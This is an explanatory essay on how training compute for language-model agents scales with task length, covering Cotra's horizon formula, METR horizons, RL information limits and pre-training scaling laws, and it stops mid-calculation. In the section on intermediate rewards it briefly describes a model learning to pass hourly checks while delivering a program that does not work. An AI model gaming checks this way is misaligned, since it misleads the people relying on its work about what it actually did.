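# Can generalisation from pre-training replace extra compute in training language models for long tasks?

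## The question and the two answers to it

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers increasingly run these models as agents. A user assigns a job, such as fixing a software bug, and the model writes code, runs it, reads the result and tries again. Within a few years, models have gone from finishing jobs that take a person minutes to finishing jobs that take hours. Researchers disagree about how much more computation is needed to train models to finish even longer jobs. The amount affects what future models will cost and how soon one could do a month of skilled work.

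Dwarkesh Patel put the question to John Schulman in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, an interview that the Dwarkesh Podcast (2024) released on 15 May 2024. Schulman had co-founded OpenAI and led its post-training team, which turns the company's raw models into usable assistants. Patel said that models could then work coherently for about five minutes, and that people wanted them to do tasks that take a human an hour, then a week, then a month. He asked whether each of those steps would require ten times more compute (computation spent on training), by analogy with the laws that govern pre-training, or whether models would by then learn from so little data that developers could go straight to tasks lasting years.

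Schulman agreed that longer tasks would need more intelligent models and would cost more to train. But he doubted that a clean law would appear unless someone set up the experiment very carefully, and he said there might be a "phase transition", a level of ability past which a model can suddenly deal with much longer tasks. He reasoned by analogy that a person planning for next month and a person planning ten years ahead probably use the same mental processes. Both put the goal into words, make a plan and take the next step, rather than learning by trial and error over the whole period.

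Schulman expected developers to train models directly on longer projects, since most training data at the time covered single steps. When Patel asked whether such training would bring human-level work at once, Schulman replied that other weaknesses would remain and that nobody knew how fast progress would be.

### How a model learns, and what learning costs

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model reads a very large body of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of a word. The training program compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make that token more probable, so every token provides a correction. The resulting model can imitate almost any page on the web.

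Reinforcement learning, or RL, usually comes after pre-training. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. A complete attempt is called an episode or a rollout. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training agents, describes a common form in which the model alternates between actions, such as a command to a computer, and observations of the results, and receives a reward of 1 or 0 only when the attempt ends. A post from the Dwarkesh Podcast points out that an attempt may run to tens of thousands of tokens before it receives that score. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) bases its argument for rising costs on this limit.

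Researchers measure the compute used in both stages in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's performance to its size, data or compute. The best-known ones concern pre-training. *Elastic Horizon* credits Kaplan and colleagues (2020) with finding that performance follows a power law in compute, and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) with finding that model size and training tokens should grow in proportion. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same percentage, so equal gains require more and more compute. Patel used this pattern in his question, but he could not take a number from these formulas because they describe how well a model predicts the next token and have no term for the length of a task.

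Sample efficiency is how few examples or episodes a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Generalisation is good performance on tasks that differ from those in training. Researchers call it transfer when skill from one stage of training reduces the data that another stage needs. Schulman said in the interview that developers might get a weak model to do almost anything if they collected enough data for each skill, whereas a stronger model might do the right thing without any training on it. Arithmetic is a simple example of generalisation across length. A model that has practised adding numbers of up to three digits may learn the rule for carrying, which works on numbers of any length.

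### Three things called "horizon"

Much of the disagreement comes from one word being used in several senses, and the compute a long task requires depends on which sense applies.

The task horizon is the time a skilled human needs for a task. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, turned it into a measure of models in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run a model on the same tasks, and fit a curve of the model's success rate against human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The model's own working time is usually shorter, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR counts a thousand one-hour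 maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and reserves "long" for work such as debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only in the light of what came before.

Human time also mixes length with difficulty. In an interview with Patel (2025), the AI researcher Sholto Douglas separated the two, treating intellectual complexity and the time a task takes as different axes. The distinction matters for Schulman's answer because, if month-long projects require more intelligent models, training for them will take a lot of compute even if their length itself adds none.

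Episode length, the number of tokens the model processes in one attempt, directly affects how much compute training uses. In standard RL, the number of tokens generated at each training step equals the number of problems, times the attempts at each problem, times the length of an attempt. For very long attempts, compute grows faster, with the square of the length, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. But training episodes can be shorter than the tasks the model later does. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) describes a method in which the model reasons for a while, writes a summary and continues from the summary. Training covers only short stretches of bounded length, but the model can chain many of them when it is used.

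The delay before a reward is the time between an action and the training signal that shows whether it helped. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, a post by the research group Epoch AI, gives two extremes. Someone balancing a pole on a hand gets feedback in under a second, while someone running a company may wait months or years. Ajeya Cotra built a forecast of training costs around a related quantity, the "effective horizon length", which Epoch AI defines as the data needed to tell whether a small change to the system makes it better or worse. The effective horizon can be far shorter than the job. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) gives the example of a customer-service call that lasts a few minutes. Much of what a model must learn for the call is how to produce sensible English, and for that the horizon is close to a single token.

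When a software project takes a programmer a month, the delay before reward may still be short if automatic tests grade the code every hour. An argument based on episode length or reward delay therefore supports a conclusion about human working time only if that measure rises with working time, which has to be shown case by case.

### The steps in working hours

Patel's steps are uneven, though they sound even. The sizes below are based on a month of 167 working hours, as in METR (2026), and a week of 40 hours.

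| Step | Growth in task length | Compute at ten times per named step | Compute at ten times per tenfold length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes to one hour | 12 times | 10 times | 12 times |
| One hour to one week | 40 times | 10 times | 40 times |
| One week to one month | about 4 times | 10 times | about 4 times |
| Five minutes to one month | about 2,000 times | 1,000 times | about 2,000 times |

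Taken literally, the rule of ten times more compute per named step is odd. A tenfold increase in task length then requires about 8 times more compute on the way to an hour, about 4 times on the way to a week and about 41 times on the way to a month, and these differences arise only from which periods have names in English. A more consistent measure is the compute multiplier, the factor by which training compute must rise to make the task horizon ten times longer. The tenfold rule is then the view that the compute multiplier is about ten.

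If training compute grows as some power *k* of the task horizon, each tenfold increase in horizon multiplies compute by 10 to the power *k*, and the tenfold rule is the case where *k* equals 1. Going from five minutes to a month takes about 3.3 tenfold increases, so total compute grows by this multiplier raised to the power 3.3. A multiplier of ten gives 2,000 times more compute, a multiplier of five about 200 times, and a multiplier of two about ten times. Modest disagreements about the multiplier therefore lead to very large disagreements about the total compute needed. METR also calls its figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so measurements are weakest at the horizons of most interest here, including the week and the month.

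### Two claims that could be false

According to the tenfold rule, if training methods stay the same, making a model's task horizon ten times longer at the same success rate takes about ten times more training compute, whether the starting horizon is five minutes or a week. The rule would be refuted if a developer reached a horizon ten times longer with the same methods and only twice the compute.

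Cotra supplied the nearest thing to a derivation. Her formula is:

Training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*<sup>α</sup>

Here *F* is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience, *H* is the effective horizon in seconds, and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* and α are constants estimated from scaling data, and *KP*<sup>α</sup> is the number of horizons' worth of experience that training requires. Training compute is proportional to *H*, so a horizon ten times as long requires ten times the FLOP. Cotra estimated that training a small model to master a new video game as fast as a person does would take about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, assuming a one-hour horizon. With a ten-hour horizon, the estimate becomes 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. She called the effective horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Applying the tenfold rule to human working time requires the further assumption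 that the effective horizon grows in proportion to it.

The opposing claim, the generalisation view, is that a model that generalises well enough needs at most a little training on long tasks to handle tasks ten times longer, with almost no extra compute, so the multiplier is close to one. This view is wrong if well pre-trained models that are competent at hour-long work keep failing at week-long work until developers use several times more compute. Schulman leaned towards this view in his reply but did not fully adopt it, since he expected longer tasks to need more compute and offered the jump only as a possibility.

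A model may generalise well because its developer used far more compute for pre-training. In that case, generalisation has moved the extra compute from RL to pre-training, and counting only RL compute would make longer tasks appear to need almost no extra compute. In any test of the generalisation view, the multiplier therefore has to cover all the training, including any extra pre-training.

The two claims differ on how many training episodes a model needs as tasks get longer, which developers could count. In Cotra's formula, a longer horizon makes each example longer but leaves the number of examples unchanged, so a developer who used 100,000 hour-long episodes would need 100,000 ten-hour episodes next. On the generalisation view, the number falls as the tasks lengthen, to a few hundred or to none. RL compute stays flat if the number of long episodes falls as fast as the compute per episode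 rises, so most of the argument depends on how fast the number falls.

Evidence that RL conveys little information is compatible with both answers. *LoRA Without Regret*, by Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, reports that RL works as well when training adjusts a small set of added parameters as when it adjusts the whole model. A believer in the tenfold rule can say that long tasks take a lot of compute to learn because RL conveys so little information, while a believer in generalisation can say that little was left to learn after pre-training.

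Patel has grown more doubtful about sample efficiency. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, from June 2026, he argues that models have improved mainly because developers added more and better data, with hundreds of human experts producing examples for each skill. That counts against easy transfer from one profession to another. It is weaker evidence about transfer from short tasks to long ones, since a model could need new data for every profession and still extend each skill from hour-long tasks to week-long ones.

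The claims also imply different rates of progress. Suppose, for illustration, that developers quadruple their training compute every year and change nothing else. With a multiplier of ten, the task horizon also quadruples each year, and growing from five minutes to a month takes about five and a half years. With a multiplier of two, it takes about 20 months. As the multiplier approaches one, compute stops limiting the pace, and the horizon could jump within a single generation of models. METR's January 2026 note accepts that growth should eventually become faster than exponential, arguing that a fully general AI would have no upper limit on task length, but it adds that there is little data on how sharply growth will accelerate.

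### Positions in between

Few people who have worked on the problem hold either claim without qualification. Cotra herself listed reasons why the effective horizon might be much shorter than the task. One is that people reach long-range decisions through short steps of reasoning, so developers might train the steps and then chain them. Another is that some long behaviours are simple. She imagines a robot that must learn to control many joints, which is hard but gives quick feedback. It must also learn that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward, which takes a long time to discover but is trivial to store. If this second lesson makes up one part in 100,000 of what the robot has to learn, the average horizon is about 1.1 steps. Cotra was unsure how closely real training resembles this example.

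*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* suggests splitting training into phases, each with its own horizon. Pre-training has a horizon of one token, and later phases have longer ones. A developer could do most of the training on short tasks and finish with a small amount on long ones. A calculation that applies the length of the final task to all of the training would then overestimate the compute needed. The post still predicts that models will need some training at long horizons, and it describes its conclusion as weak.

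*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) starts from mistakes instead of feedback. If a long task is a chain of steps and any error ruins it, a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete chains about ten times longer. Error rates usually fall as a power law in compute, so each tenfold increase in task length takes the same multiple of compute. That multiple depends on how steeply errors fall, and if they fall slowly enough, it is higher than the tenfold rule allows.

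*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023), which Schulman co-wrote the year before he spoke to Patel, offers a compromise with a formula. In theory and in an artificial test environment, the number of samples needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the length of the horizon. For a model of fixed size, each tenfold increase in horizon therefore multiplies the compute needed by a larger factor than the last. Suppose the fixed amount equals the number of samples that 100 hours of horizon would add. Going from 1 hour to 10 then raises the total by 9%, going from 10 to 100 nearly doubles it, and going from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by 5.5. A developer would see almost no effect of length when working only on short tasks, but something close to the tenfold rule on very long ones.

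## Why longer tasks should cost more to train on

The tenfold rule has simple arithmetic behind it. In RL, a developer pays for every token that the model processes in every attempt, so:

RL compute = episodes × tokens per episode × FLOP per token

If episodes become ten times as long and the other two terms stay the same, the run needs ten times as much compute. The rule has no stronger theoretical basis than this arithmetic.

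### Working out the bill

A model performs about two operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it reads or writes, a multiplication and an addition. Learning from that token takes about six more, because the training program runs the model over the text again and then works backwards to find how each parameter should change. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts a total of eight FLOP per parameter for each token of an attempt. One small run in that paper had 50 rounds of training, with eight attempts at each of 128 problems per round, for a total of 51,200 attempts, or episodes.

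Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same kind of estimate for a much larger run. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1's first RL stage had 8,000 rounds, each with 1,024 questions and 64 answers per question. That makes about 520 million episodes, with an estimated average length of 4,000 tokens. The numbers of questions and answers come from DeepSeek's earlier work, and the total could be too high by a factor of two.

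To estimate how much compute long tasks would need, suppose a developer is training a model with 100 billion active parameters (those used for a given token, which in many large models are a minority of the total). The developer sets 10,000 tasks and the model attempts each one 64 times, which makes 640,000 episodes.

| RL run | Episodes | Tokens per episode | Active parameters | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
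| Small research run | 51,200 | 4,200 | 7 billion | 1.2 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| DeepSeek R1, first RL stage | about 520 million | 4,000 | 37 billion | 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Example with long episodes | 640,000 | 1 million | 100 billion | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Example with very long episodes | 640,000 | 100 million | 100 billion | 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The last two rows can be roughly converted into working hours. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative paper on the inefficiency of RL, guesses that OpenAI's o3 wrote about a million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the length at which it succeeded half the time. If token use rises in proportion to human time, 100 million tokens correspond to about 150 hours, or nearly a working month. The guess is for a model from early 2025, and later models may use quite different amounts.

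On these assumptions, practising month-long tasks takes about a tenth of the largest published estimate of the compute used to train any one model (about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP), which is a lot but feasible. With as many episodes as DeepSeek used, the same practice would take about 4 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, or some 80 times that largest estimate. Whether training on month-long tasks is feasible therefore depends on the number of episodes.

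The example also shows how a large amount of pre-training compute can obscure the effect of episode length. If the developer has already used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on pre-training, lengthening episodes from a million tokens to 10 million raises total compute by only 1%, although RL compute rises tenfold.

### What better learning can and cannot save

Suppose better pre-training improves sample efficiency and cuts the 640,000 episodes to 6,400 at every task length. The two runs in the example would then use 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> and 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Each uses a hundredth of the compute it did before, but the run on long tasks still uses a hundred times as much as the run on short ones. Because the saving is the same at every length, it reduces the compute for both runs but leaves the compute multiplier for RL at ten.

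The multiplier falls only if the saving from pre-training grows with task length, and the length factor disappears only if the model needs no long episodes at all. So evidence that pre-trained models learn quickly does not settle the dispute over the tenfold rule unless it compares how quickly they learn at two different task lengths.

### What the formula leaves out

The figure of eight FLOP assumes that the model learns from every attempt it makes, but developers often discard attempts. A common RL method compares a group of attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from the comparison if all of them pass or all of them fail. *Divergent Paths* (2026), a study of training agents with an eight-billion-parameter model, reports that generating attempts took 89% of the compute and learning from them took 11%. At two FLOP per parameter to generate a token and six to learn from it,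 this implies that the model processed about 24 tokens for each one it learned from. Training therefore used closer to two FLOP per parameter for each processed token than eight. This figure probably varies with task length. If longer tasks lead to more groups in which every attempt fails, the developer has to generate more attempts to get the same number of useful ones.

Attention, which relates each new token to all the earlier ones, increases the compute needed for long texts. *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025) includes it as a term equal to the length of the text divided by the width of the model's internal vectors. The length at which it matters depends on the model's design. Epoch AI estimates that attention takes as much compute as everything else at around 50,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 3 70B and around 5,000 for the model underneath R1. (Epoch AI in fact reaches its eight FLOP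 by a different route, counting four for generating, because attention doubles that figure at R1's lengths, and four for working backwards.) In a single unbroken attempt of a million tokens, attention in Llama 3 70B would take on average about ten times as much compute as everything else. Working from summaries, as in *Reasoning Cache*, avoids most of this, so ten times the length again takes roughly ten times the compute.

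Time is a separate limit, because a model writes its tokens one after another. R1's 8,000 rounds required about 32 million tokens in sequence, which takes seven or eight days at 50 tokens a second. At the same speed, one attempt of 100 million tokens takes 23 days. If the developer in the example spread the 640,000 episodes over 100 rounds and waited for each round to finish, training would take more than six years. More chips allow more attempts at once but do not speed up any single attempt. Cotra anticipated this difficulty in 2020, expecting that training on horizons of years would require a model to run thousands of times per second.

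The formula also leaves out the environment in which the model acts. An agent that repairs software needs computers to run the tests, and an agent that does market research may need people to judge its report. Cotra expected running the environment to take much less computation than running the model. That seems right for software tests, but it doesn't help when the result depends on customers or a three-week laboratory experiment.

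### How little a long attempt teaches

Ord's paper counts the information that each kind of training provides, which gives one reason why the number of episodes might stay the same as tasks get longer.

At the start of pre-training, a model that knows nothing, choosing among 100,000 possible tokens, gains about 16 bits when it sees the right one. Once it knows how common each token is, it gains about 11 bits. Late in pre-training, when the model can guess most of what comes next from the context, Ord estimates the gain at about 3 bits. In RL, a pass-or-fail attempt gives the model at most one bit, however many tokens it uses. Versions of R1 used 12,000 to 23,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, so the model gained less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. On the hour-and-a-half tasks that o3 could do, the gain would be less than one bit per million tokens. Ord concludes that RL on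 tasks of that length offers about a millionth as much to learn per FLOP as pre-training.

By this count, the run of 640,000 episodes in the example above can convey at most 640,000 bits, or 80 kilobytes, whether each episode lasts a minute or a month. If specifying a skill takes a certain number of bits, and pass-or-fail scores are the only source of them, the developer needs at least that many episodes. Making the episodes longer doesn't lower this minimum, so the cost of training rises in proportion to their length.

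An episode conveys a full bit only when the model has an even chance of success. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the score conveys 0.47 bits on average, and at 99% or 1% it conveys 0.08. Suppose a model passes half of the hour-long tasks it tries but only 1% of the ten-hour ones. Each ten-hour attempt then takes ten times as much compute and conveys about a twelfth as much information, so each bit takes more than 120 times as much compute. Developers can avoid the largest increases by lengthening the tasks gradually, so that the model always works near the edge of its ability. But Ord points out that episodes also convey little information when a developer wants to raise a model's reliability from 95% to over 99% on tasks it can already do.

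Ord gives several cautions that weaken his argument considerably. His figures are upper limits, and nobody knows how close real training comes to them. A score with several levels can carry more than one bit. Some bits are also more useful than others. Whether a program works is nearly always worth knowing, while much of what a model learns in pre-training is the exact wording of unimportant text. A model that can already write each part of a program may need only a few thousand well-chosen bits to learn to complete the whole program. Counting bits therefore suggests that training needs some minimum number of episodes, but it can't show how high that minimum is.

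Ord suggests that RL has worked so well despite its inefficiency because it makes models very good at the tasks they train on, without improving them much at others. He recalls that DeepMind's Atari agents became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. If he is right about language models, developers should expect little transfer from one subject to another. However, his examples do not address whether training on hour-long programming tasks helps with week-long ones.

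### Finding the action that mattered

A pass-or-fail score also doesn't show which of the model's actions deserve credit, which is known as the credit assignment problem. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a widely used method in which the training program compares an attempt's score with the average for its group, then applies the same adjustment to every token in the attempt. If an agent makes one excellent decision and forty pointless ones in a successful attempt, training makes all forty-one more likely. The effects on the pointless decisions cancel out only over many attempts.

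In a simplified case, an attempt consists of *T* actions and the final score is the sum of small, independent contributions from each. To find out whether one action helped, the training program has to detect its contribution against the random variation of all the others. The variance of their sum grows in proportion to *T*, and so does the number of observed actions needed to average it out. A task ten times as long therefore requires ten times as many observations. But each attempt also contains ten times as many actions, so if they all exercise the same skill, the number of attempts needed stays the same, and compute rises tenfold because each attempt is ten times as long.

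That derivation of the tenfold rule depends on a condition that often fails. If each stage of the task needs its own skill, an attempt provides only one observation of each skill. The number of episodes then also rises tenfold, and compute rises a hundredfold. If the score for a stage depends only on what the model did in that stage, length adds nothing. Epoch's post on horizon length cites the growing variance as the main reason RL theory predicts that longer tasks need more samples, and finds the theoretical evidence for the rule only weakly positive.

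Mathematical guarantees for RL are even more pessimistic. *How do agents learn with horizon length, or time of tasks?*, an online essay, cites a limit on regret, meaning the reward that a learner loses compared with an ideal strategy. The limit grows with episode length to the power 1.5 and with the square root of the total number of steps. To keep the average loss per step constant under that limit, a learner facing episodes ten times longer would need a thousand times more steps. But this is a worst case for a learner that keeps a separate record for each situation and carries nothing over between similar ones, unlike a language model that has read about a million software bugs.

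According to the essay, long tasks may not always be harder. A chess grandmaster who loses a game at one minute per side might win it easily with hours to think. A manager who makes a bad hire can notice the mistake and hire someone else, but not if the task ends with the decision. Some long tasks are just a series of short ones. Learning to play a thousand games of noughts and crosses, with one total score at the end, should be hardly more difficult than learning to play one, because nothing carries over from one game to the next.

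Exploration, which means finding a success at all, can be a greater obstacle than credit assignment. Suppose an agent in a corridor must step the right way *n* times in a row before it gets any reward. An agent that moves at random succeeds about once in a thousand attempts when *n* is 10, and about once in a million when *n* is 20. The number of episodes needed grows exponentially with length, far faster than under the tenfold rule. An agent that has seen an expert walk the corridor may need no practice at all. The human text used in pre-training contains an enormous number of such demonstrations, and Epoch AI similarly observes that RL works much better on a strong base model because successes are less rare at the start.

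The program OpenAI Five beat professional players at the video game Dota 2. According to Cotra, it learned with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game takes about twenty. The essay presents it as impressive that the program still learned a manoeuvre that required an early sacrifice and helped only 20 or 30 minutes later. Cotra thinks the program won largely through superb reflexes and tactics, which made up for mediocre strategy. Both could be true, and in either case short-horizon training was enough to win a long game. It is unclear whether it would have been enough for a task where fast reflexes can't make up for mediocre strategy.

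### Cotra's effective horizon

Cotra's formula combines these difficulties into a single number, the effective horizon *H*. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, by the AI Futures Project (the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*), quotes her list of what lengthens it. The list includes rare or noisy feedback, delayed consequences, luck, and rare situations that matter a great deal. Two tasks of equal duration can therefore have very different effective horizons.

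In an interview with AI safety podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra explained the idea in terms of what counts as one data point. For a language model in pre-training, a data point is one word and the correction that follows. For a program learning StarCraft, it may be a ten-minute game and its result, and for a student it may be an hour on a hard problem and then a look at the answer in the back of the book. In evolution, it is an animal's whole life and whether it reproduced. She distinguished a long horizon from ordinary noise. If a developer revealed the correct label for only one image in ten, an image classifier would need ten times as many images, but it could process them all at once. When a result depends on a sequence of actions, though, the model has to carry out the sequence before anyone can judge it.

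Cotra used the formula to estimate what it would take to train a "transformative" model, by which she meant one whose copies would make the world economy grow about ten times faster. She split *H* into three ranges, measured in subjective seconds, which are seconds of the model's experience if it ran at human speed.

| Range | Effective horizon | Median horizon | Median training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
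| Short | 1 second to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP |
| Medium | 17 minutes to 12 days | 8.8 hours | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP |
| Long | 12 days to 32 years | about 1 year | 10<sup>38</sup> FLOP |

From the short range to the long one, the median horizon grows a millionfold and the median compute grows about ten millionfold, slightly more than proportionally. Nothing else about the model changes between the rows. The compute figures are for a model on the scale of a human brain, so they can't be used to estimate what a month of programming requires.

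Cotra's case for the long range starts from the premise that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. The standard training algorithm is far too slow for that. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 7,000 years of Dota, whereas a human professional practises for a few years. So a developer would have to train a model to be good at learning. Animals became good at learning through evolution, in which each attempt was tested over a generation lasting months or years. Cotra used generation time as a naive default for the horizon, but thought the true figure could be much lower.

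The argument looks weaker now than it did in 2020, at least for the tasks considered here. Language models can now do tasks many hours long without having been trained on anything like one signal at the end of each year of experience. This makes evolution a poor guide to *H*, but it doesn't refute the formula, since Cotra allowed for short horizons from the start. Her overall forecast is a separate matter because it also depended on the growth of computing resources, which she underestimated according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*.

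### A little long training at the end

The main objection to applying the formula directly, raised in Epoch's post, is that developers can save the long tasks for the end of training. *H* is then an average over all the examples, so a small number of long ones might hardly change it.

Long examples add little to the compute needed for training only if they are very rare. Suppose a model needs mostly one-second examples, plus some that take a month (about 600,000 seconds of work). If 1% of the examples are month-long, the average horizon is about 1.7 hours, and almost all of the compute goes into the long ones. For the long examples to use less compute than the short ones, they must make up fewer than one in 600,000 examples.

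Some people Cotra had heard from expected next-token prediction to dominate the mixture, because it builds concepts that transfer to everything else with a little further training. Others thought that a fixed share of the examples, perhaps 1% or 10%, would have to be long. The long examples would then determine how much compute training needs, and the tenfold rule would hold almost exactly. Cotra began closer to the second group and ended up very uncertain.

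The remaining opinion is the most useful here because it covers the ground between them. It supposes that skills transfer partly from each length to the next, so that every tenfold increase in horizon requires only a certain fraction of the examples needed at the level below. Each example is ten times longer, so the compute multiplier is ten times that fraction. Cotra worked out two cases for horizons from one second to 32 years:

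- If each level needs four-fifths as many examples as the one below, the average horizon is 4.4 years. The multiplier is 8, close to the tenfold rule.
- If each level needs one-fifth as many, the average horizon is 15 minutes, and the multiplier is 2.

If each level needs one-tenth as many training examples as the level with tasks ten times shorter, every level takes the same compute as the last, and below that fraction the longest tasks add almost nothing to the total. The disagreement between the tenfold rule and the generalisation view is therefore about this ratio, which experiments could in principle measure but for which Cotra had no data in 2020.

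Epoch's post expresses doubt that anyone can yet say how much long-horizon training will remain necessary. A developer could measure the effect of horizon directly, but earlier attempts by expert teams to fit scaling laws for different tasks produced widely varying exponents, which suggests that the experiments are easy to get wrong. A forecaster could instead reason from the nature of the task, but the resulting estimate would probably be too high. Someone learning to run a company, for example, gets much of the useful feedback within days, from a customer's reply or a meeting that goes badly, and no one knows how to divide the job into its separate feedback loops. In the discussion below the post, its author leaned towards shorter horizons because researchers had so far kept finding ways to turn long problems into short ones.

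### Ways to shorten the loop

Some of those ways reward the model before the task is over. In the interview with Filan, Cotra gave the example of making coffee: walking to the kitchen, putting the pot on, waiting and pouring. A developer can score each step instead of only the full cup. If a ten-hour task has a reliable check every hour, an attempt can provide up to ten bits of information, compared with one from a single final score. The information per token then stays the same however long the task is, so developers can use fewer episodes as episodes get longer. By Ord's count of bits, this removes the tenfold rule.

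Intermediate scores are reliable only if someone knows what good progress looks like in the middle of the task. Software often comes with tests that can measure this. In fields where good early moves are well understood, a human expert can judge them, as parents do when they praise a child for doing homework whose benefits are years away. Where nobody knows until the end which early decisions were right, intermediate scores reward what merely looks like progress. A model trained on them may learn to pass the hourly checks and still deliver a program that does not work.

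A learned value estimate is meant to provide the same benefit without an expert. A second model, or an added part of the first, predicts the chance that an unfinished attempt will succeed. If the prediction rises from 40% to 55% after an action, the action is credited with the 15-point increase, and the training program doesn't have to wait for the attempt to end. However, the obvious source of training data for the estimate is a collection of long attempts with known results. This approach helps if judging is much easier to learn than doing, because a modest number of long attempts can then train a judge that scores a great many actions. Cotra makes the same argument for models that learn to predict human approval. For a month-long research project, it is far from obvious that judging progress after the first week is easier to learn than doing the research.

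Value estimates can also be used to stop attempts that are likely to fail. *Divergent Paths* trains a predictor of an agent's eventual result and uses it to end some runs early. Because generation took 89% of the compute in that study, cutting tokens saves nearly the same proportion of the total. Suppose half of all attempts fail, and the predictor stops every failure a fifth of the way through. The developer then generates 60% as many tokens. But the saving is again a fixed percentage, so a task ten times longer still takes ten times as much compute, unless failures become easier to spot early as tasks get longer.

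Splitting a task shortens each training episode. *Reuse your FLOPs* starts the model from part of an earlier solution to a hard problem, so that it practises only the remainder. Applied to a ten-hour job, the same idea would let a developer save the state of the work after nine hours and have the model attempt the last hour many times. Each attempt would then take little more compute than an hour-long episode, apart from the compute needed to read the earlier tokens. Producing the earlier solution also takes compute. If the model needs *R* attempts to get a correct one, the upfront compute is *R* times that of a single attempt, or about a thousand times as much when only one attempt in a thousand succeeds.

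Training a model from a starting point it did not reach itself also has a weakness, which the essay on horizon length illustrates with chess. An expert put into a position from someone else's game may play badly because the position does not suit a style that works well from the opening. Similarly, a model trained on the tenth hour of a task, starting from tidy, correct work, may do badly when its own first nine hours have left a mess. To learn to avoid such a mess or recover from it, the model needs attempts in which its early choices have consequences later.

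People also handle long projects by splitting them. The AI Futures Project describes how a company's founder writes the first program, then raises money, then hires staff, with only a vague picture of where this will lead. On this account, working for twenty years takes many shorter skills and the ability to choose among them, keep notes and change the plan when something breaks, not a separate long-term skill. The group infers that going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks takes more new skills than going from one-year tasks to hundred-thousand-year tasks. If so, the compute multiplier should fall as tasks get longer, which is the opposite of what the arithmetic of episodes implies.

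But how well a model chooses and revises a plan can be judged only over the whole project, so at least this skill still has a long horizon when the work is split up. The skill may be simple enough to learn from a few examples, or the model may have largely acquired it already by reading how people plan. Otherwise, the developer has to pay for many long episodes.

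## What pre-training scaling laws say about saving data

Pre-training scaling laws predict that using a larger model saves surprisingly little pre-training data. A related law predicts that pre-training can greatly reduce the data needed for a new task if the developer has little data for that task.

### What the laws measure

Pre-training scaling laws predict the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over a large sample. An average loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%.

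Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the power law holds for model size and data as well as compute, and that larger models are more sample-efficient. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with over 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

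*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> + *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup>

- *L* is the loss at the end of pre-training.
- *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens.
- *E* is the loss that a perfect model would still have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The fitted value is 1.69.
- *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from the model's limited size, with *A* = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
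- *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from limited training data, with *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

None of these symbols stands for the length of a task, so the tenfold rule is only an analogy with the pre-training laws. Hoffmann and colleagues use "training horizons" to mean the number of tokens in a training run. According to the formula, ten times more compute, divided in the best way between model size and data, removes about 30% of the loss above *E*. Working out whether that improvement lets a model work twice as long or a hundred times as long requires a further theory, such as the argument about chains of steps in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*.

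Because the loss is averaged over tokens, it is also a poor measure of the abilities that long tasks need. Suppose one token in 10,000 records an important decision, such as which database to use, and a better model raises the probability of the right choice from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by about 0.0002. A researcher would hardly notice that change in a loss of around 2, even though the decision could determine whether a month's work succeeds.

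### What an infinitely large model would save

In the Dwarkesh Podcast's essay on data, Patel used the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to argue that even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data to reach the same loss. Patel was answering the common objection that, because larger models learn from less data, a model with as many parameters as the brain has synapses might learn about as efficiently as a person.

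His calculation starts from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss for its training compute. Pre-training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so adding 1% more parameters requires the same extra compute as adding 1% more tokens. At the best balance, the two additions must reduce the loss by the same amount, which gives:

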